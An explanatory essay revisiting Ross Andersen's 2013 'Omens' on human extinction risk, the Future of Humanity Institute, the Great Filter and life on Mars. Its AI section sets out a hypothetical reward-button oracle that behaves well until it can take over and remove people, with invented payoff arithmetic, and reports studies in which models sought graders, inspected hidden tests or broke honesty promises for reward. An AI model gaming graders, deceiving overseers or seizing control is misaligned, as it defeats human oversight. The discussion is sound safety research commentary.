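# Ross Andersen's "Omens" (2013) and the early public case that AI could end humanity

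## The essay, the people in it and its ranking of dangers

*Omens* is a long essay on human extinction by the journalist Ross Andersen, published on 25 February 2013 in the online magazine Aeon. It grew out of a week Andersen spent in Oxford the previous December with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group that studied the long-term fate of civilisation. Andersen reported the view, then far from mainstream, that natural disasters are unlikely to wipe out humanity but future technologies might, and that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could be the most dangerous of them.

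The omens of the title include fossils, and Andersen starts with one. In 1676 the Oxford professor Robert Plot received the end of an enormous thigh bone from a local quarry and thought it came from a giant drowned in the biblical flood. It came from a Megalosaurus and was the first dinosaur bone to enter the scientific literature. Andersen then discusses natural hazards, followed by nuclear and biological weapons, and then AI, which he covers at greater length than any other danger. The second half is about how far our descendants might spread through space, why astronomers see no sign that anyone else has done so, and what a fossil on Mars would imply. Near the end Toby Ord, another philosopher at the institute, wonders aloud whether all this matters more than global poverty.

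### The institute

Bostrom, a Swede with degrees in philosophy, mathematics and logic, founded the institute in 2005, when he was 32. Ough (2025) writes in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* that the money came from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who gave Oxford more than £70 million, and that a small part of the gift paid for a few researchers for three years. The researchers did not have to teach, and Bostrom wanted people who could work on questions with no established method.

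Daniel Dewey, who supplies most of the essay's argument about AI, studied robotics and computer science at Carnegie Mellon University and then worked as a software engineer at Google, reading academic papers on AI at night. He wrote his own paper on how to choose the motivations of an intelligent machine and sent it to Bostrom unasked, and the institute hired him a year later.

Andersen's essay gave Aeon readers a version of the argument in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* the year before the book came out. Early in 2012 Bostrom had begun a book on existential risks in general, but within months the chapter on AI had grown so long that he moved it into a separate document, which became *Superintelligence* (2014). In that bestseller, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), Bostrom argued that AI might pose a greater danger than any earlier technology, including nuclear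 weapons.

The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024. According to its closing statement, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. Staff blamed bureaucracy, and once counted 308 emails to get a single approved grant into their account. But Ough also quotes a former senior colleague who thought the institute had suffered badly for being uncooperative. He also recounts Bostrom's apology in January 2023 for a 1996 email about race and intelligence, which Bostrom called "disgusting". Oxford has given no detailed reasons for the closure.

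### What counts as an existential risk

The term "existential risk" is Bostrom's. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, a paper from the same month as the essay, he defines it as a risk that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. This definition includes a world tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow, although humanity would survive it, and excludes a war that killed billions if the survivors eventually rebuilt. Andersen writes mostly about extinction, but he borrows Bostrom's standard for ranking dangers, which is why some horrifying events rank low on his list.

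In the essay, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a computer system that can achieve goals in a wide variety of environments, which a chess program cannot do. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field.

### Natural hazards and the record of survival

Andersen takes the dangers in roughly rising order of how much they trouble Bostrom. Asteroids trouble him little. Fewer of them cross Earth's path than in the distant past, astronomers track them by telescope, and Bostrom expects that finding a large one on a collision course would prompt "an all-out Manhattan project to deflect it". Small satellites might pull it off course, or white paint might make sunlight push on it harder. Exploding stars also rank low, because no star close enough to hurt us looks likely to explode before the Sun swallows the Earth.

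Nobody can stop a supervolcano from erupting. Andersen's example is Toba, in Indonesia, which erupted some 70,000 years ago and, by his account, chilled the planet and cut humanity to a few thousand breeding pairs. He doubts that an eruption could end us now. People are far more numerous and more widely scattered than they were then, and small groups can multiply fast. He mentions research suggesting that fewer than 100 people settled the Americas. Bostrom told him that even a recovery that took 100,000 years would be brief on a cosmic scale.

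More recent evidence counts against the Toba story. Park, Lane and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-annual resolution evidence for limited impact of the 74-ka Toba eruption*, studied mud from Lake Chala, on the border of Kenya and Tanzania. A pale layer and a dark layer settle there each year, so researchers can reconstruct the climate almost season by season. The team found a film of Toba's ash 0.3 millimetres thick and, above it, traces of one unusually cool dry season followed by weak rains. The disturbance lasted less than two years. Their best maximum estimate for the cooling is about 0.5°C, and they think it unlikely that the eruption significantly affected people in Africa.

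Evidence from one African lake can't show what happened everywhere, and places under thick ash, such as parts of India, may have fared worse. Yet in *Human occupation of northern India spans the Toba super-eruption ~74,000 years ago*, Clarkson, Harris and colleagues (2020) place people there both before and after the eruption. But *Marine records reveal multiple phases of Toba's last volcanic activity*, a 2023 study of seabed sediment, still leaves open the possibility that a volcanic winter caused a population bottleneck. On balance the bottleneck now looks doubtful, which helps Andersen's ranking. He had used Toba as an example of a disaster that humanity only narrowly survived. If there was no bottleneck, then what was probably the largest eruption our species has witnessed came nowhere near ending it.

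Bostrom has a more general reason for ranking natural dangers lowest. Humanity has survived asteroids and volcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years, so it would be surprising if one of them wiped us out in the next hundred. We have no such record of surviving technologies that don't exist yet.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use humanity's survival so far to estimate how high the natural risk of extinction could be. Andersen interviewed Ord, so this test comes partly from inside the institute. They assume that natural causes give humanity a constant chance μ of extinction each year, which makes the chance of lasting t years e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. If the annual risk had been 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would have been about one in a million, which almost rules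 out a rate that high. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been one in ten, so the true rate is probably lower than that. A rate of 1 in 87,000 a year is little more than 0.1 per cent a century, and counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, makes the limit ten times lower.

The obvious objection is that any species able to look back on its record will find that it survived, however dangerous its past. Bostrom concedes in a footnote that this "anthropic shadow" somewhat blunts the argument. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled the effect. If early humans typically died out within a thousand years, and acquiring the ability to do science normally took a million, a few lucky lineages would still acquire it, but nearly all of them would have done so unusually fast and would look back on a short history. Our history is long, which suggests that the risk was lower.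 In the simplest version of the model, correcting for this effect loosens the limits on that risk by less than a factor of two.

The argument fails only if science had to take close to 200,000 years and had practically no chance of arriving earlier. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find that hard to believe, since some African communities were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe. Their limits also agree with the extinction rates of other mammals and with how long other human species lasted, so Bostrom's principle holds up for natural dangers.

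The half about technology is weaker than it sounds. A missing record removes a reason for confidence but doesn't supply a reason for alarm. Bostrom replies that if you can't tell whether a hungry lion lives in a cave, you had better treat the cave as unsafe. That is fair, but every invention lacks a record when it first appears, new plastics as much as new viruses, and nobody avoids them all. So the principle separates nature from technology but gives no way to rank technologies by danger. A short record doesn't help much either. When the same formula is applied to the 81 years since the first atomic bombs, survival so far is evidence only against annual extinction risks above roughly 3 per cent. Judging the danger of a technology therefore requires asking how it would kill everybody.

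### Nuclear war and engineered microbes

Andersen thinks nuclear war probably wouldn't end humanity. The arsenals of 2013 could burn every dense city but could not reach every person. Extinction would require a nuclear winter, in which burning cities send enough soot into the stratosphere to block the Sun, and the resulting cold kills crops. Andersen doubts that the soot would rise that high. He cites the Kuwaiti oil fires, which burned for ten months and consumed 6 million barrels a day but put little smoke into the stratosphere.

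The Kuwait oil fires are a poor comparison because oil wells burn as separate, steady jets, whereas a city that catches fire all at once can form a single blaze with a far stronger updraught. Smoke from forest fires in British Columbia in 2017 did reach the stratosphere, and it stayed there for months. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues show that even a very small chance of a fatal winter could matter. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk in that single year would have been more than four times their most cautious limit for all natural causes together. The one-in-a-thousand figure is a supposition, though, and they offer no model to support it.

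Andersen's view that some people would survive is better supported. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, a catastrophe would cause extinction only if it eliminated virtually everyone, in every environment we inhabit, and left the rest unable to sustain themselves. But Andersen only briefly considers whether the survivors would rebuild, which matters because Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe also includes permanent collapse.

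Microbes come next, because they spread by themselves and the means of making them are getting cheaper. Andersen recalls that members of the cult that gassed the Tokyo subway had travelled to Africa in search of the Ebola virus. He writes that even small, unsophisticated groups will in future be able to enhance or invent pathogens. In a purely speculative example, he also imagines a logging company whose synthetic bacteria escape and ruin the world's soil.

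Bostrom had made the biological case better a year earlier, in a question-and-answer interview with Andersen (2012) published in The Atlantic on 6 March. The interview covers much of the same ground as "Omens", including the argument from humanity's track record. In it, Bostrom points out that anyone can download the genetic sequence of smallpox or the 1918 flu, and that machines able to turn such files into real viruses are improving. Nuclear weapons need uranium or plutonium, which are hard to get. He thinks civilisation would have been doomed if someone had discovered how to make a nuclear bomb by baking sand in a microwave oven. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far we have drawn white or grey balls, but one day we may draw a black one, and we have no good way of putting it back.

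The interview also gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance of existential catastrophe this century, a figure Andersen left out of the essay. Bostrom calls such estimates typical among people who have examined the question. But he says they rest heavily on subjective judgement, and one of his sources is an informal poll, so the omission matters little.

### Why AI comes last

When Andersen asked Bostrom in 2012 which technology worried him most, Bostrom began with biotechnology and put AI "in the longer run". By the time of the 2013 essay, AI had moved to the front. Nothing in either piece suggests that biology had become safer, but in between, Bostrom's chapter on AI had turned into a book.

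*Omens* starts its case with the claim that human brains are nowhere near the limit of what is possible. Dewey observes that people are terrible at reasoning about probability, and that the ancient Greeks had all the facts they needed to discover natural selection, yet it took people thousands of years to do so. Human working memory holds about seven items at once, and Andersen sees no reason why a machine should have the same limit.

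Stuart Armstrong, another researcher at the institute, adds that a small lead might be enough. He says the difference in intelligence between humans and chimpanzees is tiny, yet there are 7 billion of us and they are an endangered species. He concludes that a slight advantage can "quickly compound and become decisive". The comparison supports "decisive", but it is poor evidence for "quickly", because *Homo sapiens* was scarce for nearly all of its some 200,000 years. A machine might compound its lead much faster than a primate did, but that needs a separate argument.

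Andersen warns against picturing such a machine as a cleverer person, since empathy came to us through evolution and isn't part of intelligence as such. An AI might take the Earth apart for materials with no more malice than builders feel towards an ant colony. AI also differs from every danger lower on the list. A volcano or a nuclear war leaves survivors in remote places, but a superintelligence that regarded people as an obstacle could look for them.

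Asked whether AI was the most severe threat in the near term, Dewey said he wasn't sure and called it "a hypothesis we are holding lightly". AI tops the list more because of Andersen's arrangement and Bostrom's book than because the institute had reached a settled view. No track record can decide the matter, so the case depends heavily on whether Dewey could describe a believable way for AI to end humanity. He tried to do this with the example of a machine that answers questions and a button that rewards it.

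## The question-answering machine with a reward button

Dewey and Armstrong had argued that the human brain is not the upper limit of intelligence and that a small lead in intelligence can be decisive. That would explain how a machine could overpower people. To conclude that a machine would cause human extinction, Dewey also needs premises about its motives.

Bostrom told Andersen to think of an AI as being like a hurricane, strong but indifferent. A program whose goal is to win at chess pursues it ruthlessly, but its actions are limited to the chessboard. If a machine can act on the physical world, its exact goal matters far more. *Omens* gives the example of an AI meant to maximise human happiness. It might treat happiness as a matter of body chemistry and conclude that the best course is to keep everyone on non-lethal doses of heroin. It might also predict that people would object, and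 protect itself from them in advance.

Dewey's general claim is that "the strong realisation of most motivations is incompatible with human existence". More energy and materials would help with nearly any project, and people live on a planet full of both. But "most" is a guess, since nobody knows how to count possible motivations, and engineers don't pick one at random. Many goals can also be completed. A machine told to book a table for Friday is finished once the table is booked. So the claim can't show that any particular AI would be dangerous. It does make it plausible that a goal with no upper limit, like the one Dewey's button creates, could be dangerous even if it differs only slightly from what people care about.

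### From good behaviour to takeover

An oracle AI can act on the world only by answering questions. Bostrom named it after the priestess at Delphi. Andersen discusses it because it looks safe. He writes that no sensible society would hand its affairs over to an AI, but that somebody might one day see no harm in an oracle.

Dewey makes his oracle a reinforcement learner, a system trained to favour whatever behaviour has brought it more reward. People press a button on its side whenever it gets an engineering problem right, and its goal is to maximise the number of presses "over the entire future". People expect it to do this by solving problems, and at first it does. It designs a flying car and adds safety features that nobody had thought of. It might help people to live longer and to reach space. They come to use it a great deal and feed it more and more information about the world.

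One day people ask the oracle to cure a rare disease. It gives them the gene sequence of a virus that should attack the disease, and they build the virus. It turns out to be a microscopic factory that the oracle controls and can use to make any technology it needs. The oracle converts much of the Earth into machinery that guards its reward button and presses it as fast as possible. Then it deals with threats to future presses, with people near the top of the list and asteroids and the expansion of the Sun further down.

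The machine's goal stays the same throughout: to get button presses. It works honestly at first because that is the best way to get them while people control the button.

The gene sequence is the least believable step, because an untried design would have to work the first time and get past everyone who examined it. But the argument would hold with a different example, as long as people carried out instructions they couldn't fully check. Years of excellent answers would give them good reason to do so.

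Andersen then imagines locking the oracle away and restricting what it can tell anyone. Dewey replies that its owners would still be caging "a very powerful, very intelligent system that is your enemy". They would also have to give it some information about the world, or it would be useless.

### When a takeover would pay

Dewey gives no figures, but some invented ones show how the incentive works. Suppose honest service would earn the oracle 500,000 presses in total. A successful takeover would earn it one press a second for 1,000 years, or about 3.15 × 10¹⁰ presses. A failed attempt would earn it none, because people would switch the machine off. If the chance of success is p, an attempt yields an average of p × 3.15 × 10¹⁰ presses, which exceeds 500,000 once p passes about 1 in 63,000. Below that, honest service yields more presses on average, so the machine behaves well.

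An oracle that tried to take over at odds of 1 in 63,000 would almost certainly fail, and the attempt would warn people. Dewey's oracle gives no warning because it waits until it has a decisive advantage. Waiting makes sense as long as the odds keep improving. If the chance of success is 1 in 1,000 today and will be 1 in 2 after another year of growing trust, an attempt today would yield about 30 million button presses on average, and an attempt next year about 16 billion. But an oracle that expected its owners to replace it next month would have no reason to wait that long, so Dewey's scenario requires an oracle that expects to stay in service.

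It also requires a machine that cares about the distant future. Suppose instead that the oracle values only the presses it receives within the current hour, and that honest answers earn 20 of them. A takeover that needs months of preparation would earn no presses in that hour, even if it were certain to succeed, so the oracle would have no incentive to attempt it.

In an intermediate case, a press loses half its value for every year of delay, and honest service brings 10,000 presses a year for 50 years, again 500,000 in total. A takeover that earned nothing for its first ten years would then be worth attempting only if its chance of success were above roughly one in three.

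A machine that maximizes only the next hour's reward can still be dishonest, because a wrong answer that looks right also gets the button pressed within the hour.

### The argument before and after the essay

Dewey had already made the argument in his 2011 paper *Learning What to Value*. He wrote that reinforcement learning can only define agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward. Since people want other things, a very intelligent agent of this kind would often work against them.

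His remedy was an agent he called a value learner. A utility function gives every possible course of events a score, and the value learner starts out unsure which utility function it should maximise and learns from evidence. It rates a course of events h by the sum Σ P(U | h) × U(h) over all candidate functions U, where P(U | h) is the probability that U is the right one given what has happened. A reward learner treats a button press as the goal, whereas a value learner treats it as evidence of what people want. If the machine pressed the button itself, the press should provide no such evidence. The hard part is now specifying P correctly, because P determines what counts as evidence.

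This is probably the paper that Dewey sent to Bostrom. Andersen gives no title, but his description of a paper on "motivation selection in intelligent agents" fits. The dates also fit, since a draft was online by April 2011, when Tyler (2011) linked to it in an internet discussion group, and Dewey was working at the institute by December 2012. Another member of the group, Curt Welch, complained that the draft never mentioned reinforcement learning by name. But he agreed with an appendix, "Ultraintelligent Reward Maximizers Behave Badly", in which Dewey argued that such machines would eventually tamper with their own reward.

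Some who accepted that point doubted that such a machine could take over the world. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, which cites Dewey's paper, sets reinforcement learners aside because those then in use had no model of themselves. Such a learner might seize its own reward signal, but it couldn't protect or improve its own hardware and might never become superintelligent. That doubt was reasonable for the programs of the time, but it is weaker now that language models can describe how their developers train and grade them.

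Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne made the argument more formally in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). They imagine a box that displays a number for how well the world is going, and a camera that reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. Everything the agent has seen fits two hypotheses: that reward depends on the number on the box, or that it depends on the number in front of the camera. The agent can test them by holding up a card with a higher number to the camera. If the reward goes up, the agent has learned that it can get more reward by controlling what the camera sees, and it can always use more resources to make that control a little more secure.

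Dewey stipulated that the oracle's goal was button presses, whereas Cohen and his co-authors describe how an agent could arrive at such a goal by experiment. Their conclusion still assumes that the agent plans rationally under uncertainty and has no strong built-in bias towards the interpretation its designers intended.

### Does training by reward make a system want reward?

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2022 that training a system with reward doesn't necessarily make it want reward. Reward determines how training changes the system, for example by strengthening a line of thought that led to a correct answer. An oracle rewarded for solving engineering problems might therefore end up strongly disposed to solve them but with no interest in the button, and so no reason to take over the world to press it.

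This refutes any claim that a reinforcement learner *must* end up like Dewey's oracle, though some still might. Researchers call the oracle's disposition reward-seeking, which means acting to obtain the reward signal itself rather than to do the task the signal was meant to measure. Whether training makes reward-seeking more common depends on what a system already does when training begins.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show why with an equation that biologists use to describe natural selection. Let s measure how strongly an answer shows some trait, and let ω be the factor by which one round of training multiplies that answer's probability. The average level of the trait, T, then changes by

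ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs].

The last term is zero for any trait that can be identified from the answer alone, because the same answer always gets the same score. Only the covariance remains, so a trait spreads if training makes the answers that show it more likely. If 2 per cent of a model's answers involve guessing what the grader wants, and a round of training makes each of those answers 1.5 times as likely, the share rises to 3 per cent. If no answers involve such guessing, training has none to make more likely and the share stays at zero, which illustrates Turner's point.

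The team tested this on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with a hint from the user, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the hints were right at least half the time in training, the model followed almost every wrong hint in later tests. Training had made it more likely to agree with the user because agreeing often coincided with being right.

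Reward-seeking could spread in the same way, and varied training might help it. Working out what the grader rewards is useful in both chess and coding, so training on either can reinforce it, while a trick that works only in chess gets no reinforcement from coding tasks. In the toy mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking dominates by the end of training if the tasks are diverse enough, even when it starts out very rare. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a broader framework for measuring such training pressures. It similarly predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours general strategies such as reward-seeking. Both works explain how a real system could come to resemble Dewey's oracle, but a prediction about training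 pressures can't show that any particular model does.

### Testing real models

A model that tries to please its grader behaves the same as one that tries to do the job, as long as the grader rewards doing the job. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about their graders. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader favoured one way of writing code and the users or developers favoured another. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were swapped. If each copy then wrote code the way its supposed grader favoured, the original version had already been influenced by graders' preferences.

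The team first tried the method on models deliberately trained to please a grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified which of the three each model was trained to please every time. When the team applied the method to o3, later versions tended to favor the grader more than earlier ones did. Their choices changed little when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and leadership.

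They also ran a higher-stakes test, in which a model had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to complete a task. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when its documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9 per cent when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The late version had already been breaking the promise nearly 87 per cent of the time before it saw any documents, so reading about a grader that rewarded finishing the task hardly made it less honest. The experiment did show that its honesty depended on what it thought would earn reward.

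This is the best evidence so far for the step that Turner questioned, from training by reward to acting for the sake of reward. But the models tested were intermediate versions of o3 without safety training, not the one the public used. The method also can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other aim, although Dewey's oracle is of the first kind. The result may not generalize either. The LessWrong user vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce it on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning, and found no effect. One failed replication on a different model doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it is evidence against assuming that this kind of training automatically produces reward-seeking.

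Cheating is easier to observe. According to Højmark and colleagues, the evaluation organisation METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used its early submissions on a task to learn about the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In Højmark and colleagues' own tests for reward-seeking, early and late versions of o3 also looked for the grader in up to a third of their attempts, for instance by opening the script that would score them.

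Such behaviour supports Dewey's remark that a machine might find "other, more efficient ways" of securing its reward. But cheating alone doesn't show a desire for reward, since a model may have learned shortcuts as habits. The absence of cheating is also hard to interpret, because models sometimes recognise that they are being tested.

Højmark and colleagues found a link between cheating and reward-seeking. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat shifted its behaviour towards the grader's supposed preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

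None of this work tests the second half of Dewey's story. The cheating earns reward within the current task, as a false answer would for an oracle that cared only about the next hour. The experiments don't measure whether a model would give up reward now to get more of it years later, or hold back until it was strong enough to win. Nor do they show that an AI could design something that would let it overpower everyone. The lack of evidence about long-term reward-seeking is the most important gap, because the incentive to take over depends on caring about distant reward.

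### Would a better reasoner cooperate?

In a 2013 discussion on Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar flight, some of the essay's first critics called Dewey's claim about motivations "flatly untrue" and argued that a better reasoner would cooperate.

Cooperation is often the smartest policy even for a selfish agent, and Dewey's oracle cooperates for most of the story. But cooperation benefits it only while the other side has something to offer or can resist. At the start, people press the button and can switch the machine off, so it gains by helping them. Once it can press the button itself and defend it, it no longer needs their help, and they might still interfere. A better reasoner with the same goal would notice this sooner.

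Economists might answer that the strong gain from trading with the weak, even when the strong are better at everything. That result assumes that the strong can't take what the weak own, and that the work of the weak is worth more than their upkeep. For example, farmers kept far fewer horses after the tractor arrived, even though horses could still pull ploughs.

The critics would be right about a machine that faced rivals of similar strength, or one that could never be sure of winning. They would also be right if clear thinking led any mind to care about others. But Dewey's oracle could understand what people value and still have no goal except getting the button pressed.

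## What life on Mars would mean, and how much future lives count

In the second half of *Omens*, Andersen turns from AI to astronomy. Over dinner, Bostrom told him he hoped Curiosity, the rover NASA had recently landed on Mars, would find no trace of life there. He thought a dead Mars would be good news for humanity and a fossil would be a bad omen.

### The silent sky

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues where all the aliens were. Our galaxy has on the order of 100 billion stars, and many of its planets are far older than Earth. A civilisation with a long head start could have filled the galaxy by now. Bostrom's *Where Are They?* (2008), an earlier and fuller version of the Mars argument, describes AI-controlled probes that mine raw materials wherever they land and build copies of themselves. At a tenth of the speed of light, they would reach every planet in the galaxy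 within a couple of million years, yet astronomers have found no sign of life beyond Earth.

A preference for staying at home could explain why we haven't seen aliens only if every civilisation stayed home for good, because a single expanding one would be enough to fill the galaxy.

The economist Robin Hanson, a research associate at the institute, coined the term "Great Filter" for whatever stops dead matter from giving rise to civilisations that spread across a galaxy. Hanson's *The Great Filter* (1998) lists nine stages in this process, starting with a suitable star system and including simple cells, complex cells, sex, many-celled life and tool-using animals. Humanity is at the eighth stage, and the ninth is colonisation. Since nothing among a billion trillion stars seems to have reached the ninth, at least one step must be much harder than it looks, or several must be fairly hard. If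 eleven steps each let through one candidate in a hundred, only one in 10²² would pass them all. We may have a long future if the hard steps are behind us, but if the hard step is the next one, we will probably fail at it.

Life appeared early on Earth, but that doesn't show that this step was easy. Hanson explains why with an example in which someone has one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and the locks would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. They will nearly always fail, but when they succeed, the last two locks take about 0.24 hours each on average, although one is ten times harder than the other. Similarly, anyone who can ask about the history of life lives on a planet where every step happened in time, so we can't use the dates in Earth's fossil record to work out how hard the hardest steps were. A second planet would give us much better evidence.

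### What a find would change

The table shows how the inference works, using illustrative inputs because nobody knows the real ones. It assumes that the filter lies in only one of three places and starts with equal odds on each.

| Where the filter lies | Starting probability | Chance of finding independent microbes | Probability after that find | Chance of finding a vertebrate fossil | Probability after that find |
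|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 33% | 0.01 | 2% | 0.0001 | 0.2% |
| Complex life | 33% | 0.2 | 49% | 0.001 | 2% |
| Still ahead | 33% | 0.2 | 49% | 0.05 | 98% |

Because the starting odds are equal, the probability that the filter is "still ahead" after finding microbes is 0.2 / (0.01 + 0.2 + 0.2), or about 49 per cent. Microbes would nearly rule out the origin of life as the filter, but they wouldn't show whether complex life is hard to evolve. A vertebrate fossil would nearly rule out both steps, which is why Bostrom thinks it would be the worst news ever printed on a newspaper's front page.

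The result also depends on the starting odds. Someone who began with 60 per cent on the origin of life as the filter, 30 on complex life and 10 on a filter still ahead would put only 23 per cent on "still ahead" after finding microbes. Bostrom is right that no news is good news, but the effect is small. With the table's inputs, finding no microbes lowers the chance that the filter is still ahead from 33 per cent to 31.

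### Where the inference can fail

Bostrom told Andersen that any discovery of life "that didn't originate on Earth" would be a bad sign, which is too broad. Rocks knocked off one planet can land on another, and a commenter on Centauri Dreams suggested that life might have begun on Mars and travelled here. In that case Martian microbes wouldn't have originated on Earth, but they would still be evidence of only one origin of life. Bostrom's 2008 article correctly specified life that had evolved independently, and Hanson had already written that if one planet seeded the other, "we don't know much more than we did before". The objection is much weaker for a vertebrate fossil, because complex animals would have evolved twice even if the two planets had shared their first microbes.

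The argument also assumes, less obviously, that the odds of success at one step are unrelated to the odds at another. Verendel and Häggström (2015), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, split the path into three probabilities: r, that a planet develops simple life; s, that simple life leads to a civilisation like ours; and q, that such a civilisation becomes visible across the universe. The silent sky implies that r × s × q is tiny. If the three are independent, finding life suggests that r is fairly large, so s or q must be smaller, and our prospects look worse. But some universes might be better than others at producing complexity of every kind. When Verendel and Häggström made the three probabilities perfectly correlated, finding life made our prospects look better. They consider that assumption too extreme, and it is reasonable to say we don't know how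 strong the correlation is. So Bostrom's conclusion is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the silence alone.

The most damaging criticism came from the institute itself. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue that the silent sky should never have surprised anyone. People usually estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying best guesses for the probability of each step needed to produce one, which treats every guess as certain. Suppose there are nine steps, each with a probability between 0 and 0.2. Using the midpoint of 0.1 for all nine gives an average of one civilisation per billion stars, or 100 in a galaxy of 100 billion, and the chance of an empty galaxy is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But if each probability could equally well be anywhere in its range, the galaxy is empty 21 per cent of the time, because a few of the steps may be much less likely than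 0.1.

Our real uncertainty is far greater, especially about how often life begins. Using their own estimates, Sandberg and colleagues put the chance that we are alone in the galaxy at 52 per cent before accounting for the silence, and at between 53 and 99.6 per cent afterwards, depending on which observations they use. Accounting for the silence greatly lowers their estimate of how often life begins but hardly changes their estimate of how long civilisations last, so the silence is only very weak evidence that we will soon die out.

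That weakens the omen in the sky more than the omen on Mars. The result depends on how little we know about the early steps, and Sandberg and colleagues say it could change if the uncertainty about them shrank to less than seven orders of magnitude. Finding life on Mars that arose independently would remove much of that uncertainty. Microbes might not remove enough, since the later steps to intelligence could still be very hard, but a vertebrate would remove far more.

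### The evidence from Mars

No rover has confirmed life on Mars. The best candidate is a rock called Cheyava Falls, which Perseverance, Curiosity's successor, examined in a dry riverbed in July 2024. The Planetary Society's *A biosignature on Mars?* (2025) describes signs of organic molecules, the carbon compounds that life is built from, and scattered dark and bright spots. On Earth, such patterns come mainly from microbes or from chemical reactions that microbes can feed on. In September 2025, NASA announced that a sample of the rock contained a potential biosignature, or possible trace of life. JPL's *NASA Says Mars Rover Discovered Potential Biosignature Last Year* (2025) calls it the mission's best candidate for signs of ancient microbes. But Nicky Fox, NASA's head of science, told reporters that "we don't know for sure that's what it is", according to Gizmodo.

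The case has since become somewhat stronger. Gohd (2026), in *Did NASA just find evidence of ancient life on Mars?*, reports hundreds of detections of organic material in two mudstones, the firmest evidence of organics so far in the crater Perseverance is exploring. But ordinary chemistry can also make organic molecules, and Inyama (2026), in *A Mars rover found organic carbon just sitting on a rock*, writes that only samples brought back to Earth can settle the question.

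Even a confirmed find would be microbial life, the milder of the two cases in the table. Scientists would also have to show that the microbes arose separately from life on Earth, and spots in a rock billions of years old may not preserve enough evidence to tell.

### Why AI is a poor candidate for the filter

Machines like Dewey's oracle could connect the two main arguments of *Omens* by explaining why the sky is silent, but only if nearly every civilisation built one and died. Bostrom's 2008 article does include hostile superintelligence in its list of existential risks. Sandberg and colleagues point out, however, that if 99 per cent of civilisations destroyed themselves, the remaining 1 per cent would still leave most of the puzzle of the silent sky.

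Another problem with hostile AI as an explanation for the filter is that it would outlast its makers. Dewey's oracle guards its button against asteroids and the expansion of the Sun, and a machine with such plans would have reason to seek resources from other stars. Hanson similarly argues that probes sent out to destroy life would have good reason to colonise the places they visited, since they could then make more probes and deny resources to rivals. If such machines were common, we should see their work, or they should already have reached us. An AI could be the filter only if it reliably killed its makers and then stayed at home or broke down.

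So the silent sky is no reason to fear Dewey's oracle in particular. It isn't much reassurance either, because if civilisations are very rare, there may have been no others to build such an oracle. The arguments about AI and Mars have to be judged separately.

### Counting future lives

Andersen then asks how much human extinction would matter. It would kill everyone alive and prevent the lives of all our potential descendants, who could number in the trillions. For that reason Bostrom puts reducing existential risk above every other humanitarian project, even the eradication of smallpox, which has saved 100 million lives.

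In his 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom calculates that if a billion people at a time can live on Earth for another billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10¹⁶ future lives. Lowering the chance of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then save 100 million lives on average, as many as the eradication of smallpox saved. A change in risk that small is impossible to measure. Bostrom also gives much larger figures for a future in which people settle other stars.

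When Andersen met Toby Ord, who co-wrote the paper on Fermi's question, Ord was dividing his time between existential risk and global poverty. He had founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to charity, and he and his wife hoped to give away £1 million over their careers. "I'm not sure if existential risk is a bigger issue than global poverty," he said, but he was finding it "increasingly plausible" that existential risk was the biggest moral issue in the world.

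Ord had made up his mind by the time he published *The Precipice* (2020). In the book, he calls safeguarding humanity's future the defining challenge of our time and puts the chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six, and from AI alone at one in ten. In a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, he said that the shift from reinforcement learners that played games to language models trained on human writing had eased some of his worries about AI, but that the race between companies had added others.

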